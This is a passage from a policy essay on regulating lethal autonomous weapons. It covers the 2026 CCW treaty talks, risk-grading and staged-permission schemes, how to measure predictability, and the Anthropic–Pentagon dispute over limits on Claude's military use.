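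However, an army could encrypt the list or change it overnight. A drone that attacks only vehicles also kills the people inside them, and states would have to agree on whether an attack on a motorcyclist targets the motorcycle or the rider. The ban is clearer than a reliability standard, but inspectors would still need access to the weapon, and no treaty text so far provides for inspectors.

It may also be unclear what counts as the weapon, a problem the lawyer Aurel Sari examines in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The September expert text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together", while an earlier draft required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari points out that a military weather station might send data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The earlier wording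 excluded the weather station, but the September wording may not. In a network, one sensor might find a target, another confirm it, and a third device attack it, and the combination could change from one attack to the next.

This matters for testing as well as treaties. An army might run 3,000 trials without a failure using one camera and one recogniser, then connect the recogniser to a different camera during a battle. The trials would be much weaker evidence about the new combination, even though nobody had changed the software.

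### Existing law and voluntary guidance

In March 2026 the United States again resisted fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Several other states wanted binding language requiring human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life. Russia takes a similar position to the United States. In an automatic transcript of a September preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate argues that existing law applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

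Existing law forbids attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians and requires feasible precautions, but it does not specify how many trials a commander needs before sending a drone over a town. Voluntary guidance could fill that gap and change quickly as testers learned more. But officials can ignore it when it is inconvenient, and nothing ensures that it is based on evidence rather than military need.

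Austria's delegate warned at the same meeting that separate national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. Separate approaches would at least show which one handles unforeseen failures best if states shared their results, but they rarely do.

### Grading weapons by risk

Blanchard and colleagues propose a scheme that would permit, restrict or prohibit a weapon according to its risk. They adapt it from the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also has to judge harms with many interacting causes. An assessor starts with four determinants, which for a drone that hunts armoured vehicles might look like this:

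- Hazard is what could do the harm, such as a recogniser that misreads buses, a large warhead or a long flight.
- Exposure is who or what the hazard could reach, such as civilians on a nearby road.
- Vulnerability is what makes them easier to hurt, such as having no shelter or being unable to leave.
- Response is what could reduce the harm, such as a geographical limit, a way to call off the attack or an outside audit.

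Each determinant has drivers, the individual facts behind it. Drivers can add up, make one another worse or trigger one another. A jammed radio, for example, could remove the operator's control just as the drone drifts towards a town. The assessor also considers risks from outside the weapon, such as political pressure to skip tests, and risks that regulation creates, such as losing a weapon that would have protected civilians.

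The assessor then looks up the severity and likelihood of the harm:

| Severity | Up to 20 percent | 20–40 percent | 40–60 percent | 60–80 percent | Over 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
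| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The most original part is an adjustment that worsens a weapon's risk rating when knowledge is weak. The Pentagon's own hazard table has no such adjustment. For example, if assessors place a wrong attack in the lowest band of likelihood on weak evidence, it gets the same rating as an event in the next band backed by strong evidence. For serious harm, this raises the weapon's rating from negligible risk to high. Assessors judge the evidence by how much relevant data there is, how sound the assumptions are, how well people understand the weapon, and whether experts agree.

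The table would need a lot of work before an army could use it. Its first column runs from an impossible event to one with a 20 percent chance, so a weapon with a 1 in 10 chance of causing serious harm would count as a negligible risk if the evidence was strong. The rating also depends on the period the assessor chooses. A drone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong attack on each mission falls in the first column, but over 1,000 missions it has a 63 percent chance of at least one wrong attack and falls in the fourth. If the harm is serious, the drone's rating changes from negligible to extreme. Blanchard and colleagues call the table a starting point and note that critics have found faults in such tables generally.

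A grade alone would not decide whether states permitted the weapon. Blanchard and colleagues would also weigh the risk against the community's appetite for it, using a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × A) / (C × B)

*I* is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle such as protecting civilians, and *C* is how important the weapon is for a competing interest such as national defence. *A* and *B* are the weights the community gives the two principles in general. A high result favours protection. The formula deliberately omits numbers, because they could look arbitrary.

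Supporters of fixed rules worry that the result can change even when the weapon and the evidence about it stay the same. To illustrate with invented numbers, if *I* is 4, *C* is 2 and the two general weights are equal, the result is 2, which favours restricting the weapon. If a war raises *C* to 8, the result falls to 0.5, which favours using it. Blanchard and colleagues would reply that any honest decision has to consider military need, and that a formula makes the trade-off visible. That is true, but officials can still overstate the need.

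The scheme also requires a community whose appetite for risk counts. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of armies, civilians, humanitarian organisations and others to decide, and admit that defining a global community will be hard. The people who benefit from a drone and those it might hit by mistake are often on opposite sides of the front, so averaging their preferences would not mean much.

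### Standards that researchers keep revising

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes first separating weapons that depend on modern AI from older ones. A system would face stricter oversight if it cannot work without machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places, and if the learned part contributes to decisions about lethal force. Harpy would not qualify, because its simple tracking is predictable. Software that only advises a commander on whom to attack could qualify, even if a person makes every decision.

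One reason given for involving specialists is a failure a general might not expect. Engineers may train a recogniser on pictures from many climates but test and tune it only in temperate Europe. The tuning can make it worse in the tropics, even though the original training included them. A reviewer who looked only at the list of training pictures would think the tropics were covered.

They want states to agree on how to test performance in changed conditions and how to document failures that appear after deployment. A voluntary international consortium would keep revising these standards, much as engineers revise internet protocols, and each government would test its own weapons to avoid revealing secrets. They prioritize real-world performance over the ability to explain a decision because nobody has a good standard for explanations of complex models.

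The proposed consortium would help to establish what is unknown about a weapon, but it would do less to stop a government from using one that failed the tests. The proposal suggests that it could coordinate audits and verify compliance, but states would join voluntarily and do the testing themselves, so a state could probably hide a bad result.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want fixed prohibitions on AI making nuclear launch decisions, even with human oversight, and on AI commanding human soldiers. They consider the dangers in both cases out of proportion to any benefit. The ban on launch decisions fits the example of the two-year choice well, since nobody can take back a launch after learning it was a mistake.

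### How unpredictable is too unpredictable?

Blanchard and colleagues object to the Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons because predictability is a matter of degree. But laws often set limits on things that vary by degree, as speed limits do. Deciding how to measure a weapon's predictability is harder than setting the limit.

A failure rate alone doesn't measure how predictable a weapon is. A fuze that fails in 2 percent of firings, year after year, is unreliable but quite predictable. A recogniser that has failed only once in 10,000 trials, in a way nobody can explain, is more reliable than the fuze but less predictable. An upper bound on the failure rate doesn't separate known kinds of failure from unknown ones. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new kind of failure comes closer to what people mean by unpredictability, but it applies only to conditions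 like those in the tests.

The Red Cross's wording also requires that somebody can explain the weapon's effects. Read strictly, this could prohibit nearly every weapon with a modern recogniser, since engineers can seldom explain why a network gave a particular score. On a looser reading, it would be enough to explain that the network had learned from pictures of tanks. The Red Cross might reply that only the effects need explaining, and that tight limits on where and how the weapon operates, such as keeping it to an area of sea without civilian ships, can make the effects clear even when the recogniser is hard to understand.

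That reply makes the ban workable but less fixed. Suppose a treaty prohibited using a learning weapon in conditions for which its owner had fewer than 3,000 representative trials. The rule would never change, but the weapon could be used in more conditions as its owner completed more trials. Somebody would have to define a representative trial and check the records, as adaptive oversight also requires.

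### What the treaty talks settled

The September expert text does not provide a measure. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as references to design and development and to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch, which supports a treaty, attributes the weaker text to Russia, the United States and some others.

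The text kept a requirement for human control and judgement to ensure compliance with the law. According to the chair's summary in September, the measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of a weapon in different circumstances. This requirement keeps part of the Red Cross's idea but does not define how much understanding is enough.

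The December 2025 draft from the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) would have told states not to make, acquire or stockpile weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, apart from the minimum needed for training and countermeasures. The rule is clear, but a lawyer must first find that a weapon cannot comply, and a lawyer cannot examine in advance a failure that nobody has foreseen. Turkey also put on record that it read the word "must" in the September text as restating obligations that states already had, according to a United Nations transcript.

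Support for a binding treaty grew during the autumn. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert text. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly committee resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The Red Cross described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

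Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed a faster timetable, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador preparing the conference suggested a compromise of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The conference adopted neither proposal and ended on 21 November with an agreement to work towards an accord by 2028, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

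About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Any of the convention's 128 members can block a proposal because decisions require consensus. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

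The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, Anews reports. Treaty supporters could also go to the General Assembly, where no single state can veto a treaty. They might get a stronger text there, but probably without the states that make many of the weapons.

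### Finding out and stopping

Adaptive oversight can respond only to failures that officials hear about. Suppose a weapon makes a wrong attack in 1 percent of its uses and officials learn of one wrong attack in ten. On average, they will first learn of one after 1,000 uses, when the weapon will have made about ten wrong attacks. If the army uses the weapon 100 times a day and takes two weeks to stop using it, it should expect another 14.

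In this example, the slow decision does more damage than the missing reports. An army could prevent much of that damage by authorizing one person to stop all launches within an hour. That person should not work for the command that wants the weapon or need to prove that a second failure is likely. A regulator could also make permission expire after a fixed number of uses unless somebody renews it. Most current rules let a weapon stay in use until an official acts to stop it.

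The army would still need to know what each weapon hit. If a drone has no antenna, the army could send another aircraft to photograph the site, or launch the drone only where its own soldiers could inspect the wreckage. If neither is possible, officials should not count the use as a success just because nobody complained.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's

A supplier can sometimes refuse a use that an army wants. In February 2026, according to Just Security, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over the use of Anthropic's language model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

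Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for defence and offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable. He held a firm limit for the time being but based it on evidence that could change.

Pentagon officials said they had no wish to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but they objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations its product could support. Their objection was reasonable, since voters can replace a government but not a supplier's management, and a commander in an emergency cannot wait for a company's permission. Anthropic replied that it knew its model's weaknesses and should not have to sell the model for a use it considered unsafe.

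When Anthropic refused to drop its limits, Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking publicly about the dispute. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case. The court gave more weight to the department's control over its suppliers during a war than to the company's financial losses.

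These were preliminary rulings about the government's powers, and neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for a weapon. A supplier's refusal is useful as a safeguard because the people who know the software best can act quickly. But the army can buy from another supplier, and a supplier that fears losing its government business has a strong reason not to refuse.

### One weapon under different rules

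Suppose a drone that attacks armoured vehicles completes 1,000 tests without a failure. The army then uses it 199 times without trouble. On the 200th use, it misidentifies a combine harvester under a tarpaulin as a target and dives into it, killing a farmer, an error nobody had listed as a hazard.

The tests had put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.3 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure within 200 uses was 45 percent. The accident therefore does not show that the testers did anything wrong. It was consistent with their results, although nobody could have predicted what form it would take.

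The rules would treat this weapon very differently:

| Rule | Before the 200th use | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on every autonomous weapon | No use | No change |
| Ban on weapons that target people | Allowed, because the drone hunts vehicles | Still allowed |
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Depends on the measure | Depends on the measure |
| Fixed threshold, with an upper bound below 0.5 percent | Allowed | Depends on which trials count |
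| Staged permission | Allowed in small batches | Launches stop until a review |

A complete ban would have saved the farmer, but the army would have lost whatever the other 199 flights achieved. Under a ban on unpredictable weapons, the manufacturer would probably have offered the 1,000 clean tests as proof that the weapon was predictable. Critics could cite the accident to argue that it was not, but if engineers found the cause within a week, the manufacturer could claim that the effects were explainable after all.

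The threshold is less precise than it looks, because the result depends on which trials officials count. If they count tests and real uses together, the drone has failed once in 1,200 trials. The upper bound on its failure rate is then about 0.4 percent, and the drone may keep flying over farmland the next morning. If they count only the 200 real uses, the bound is about 2.4 percent and the drone must stop. The rule has to specify beforehand which trials count, or each side will choose the count that suits it.

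Under staged permission, officials allow a limited number of uses, check the results, and only then allow more. One version could work like this:

1. Officials set each batch so that the army should expect no more than 0.1 wrong attacks, given the upper bound.
2. The army establishes what every drone in the batch hit before it launches the next batch.
3. If there were no failures, officials recalculate the bound and the batch grows.
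4. If a drone fails in a way nobody had listed, all further launches stop automatically.
5. Somebody outside the command that uses the drone decides when and where it may fly again.

With 1,000 clean tests, the first batch would be 33 drones. If real use resembled the tests, so that officials could count both together, the next batches would be 34, 35, 36, 37 and 39. The 200th use would fall in the sixth batch, and the 14 drones left in that batch could repeat the mistake if the army had launched them all at once and could not recall them. Under the threshold, by contrast, the army could have had hundreds of drones in the air.

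If the review did not find the cause and officials still considered the old tests relevant, counting the failure would cut the next batch to about 25. If the review found that tarpaulins confuse the recogniser, the army could keep the drones away from farmland during the harvest while engineers retrained the software. The new version would then need its own trials. If nobody had ever tested the drone near farms, officials should have permitted much less use there from the start.

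Staged permission did not save the farmer, and it would be slow in an emergency. A commander facing 300 tanks would have good reason to launch more than 39 drones. The rule could let a named senior officer exceed the batch limit for a few days, as long as the extra flights were recorded and the old limit applied again afterwards.

It also depends entirely on the second step. If the drone had no antenna and nobody inspected the site, the army might have recorded the harvester as a destroyed tank. The sixth batch would then have appeared error-free, and officials would have allowed 40 drones in the next one.
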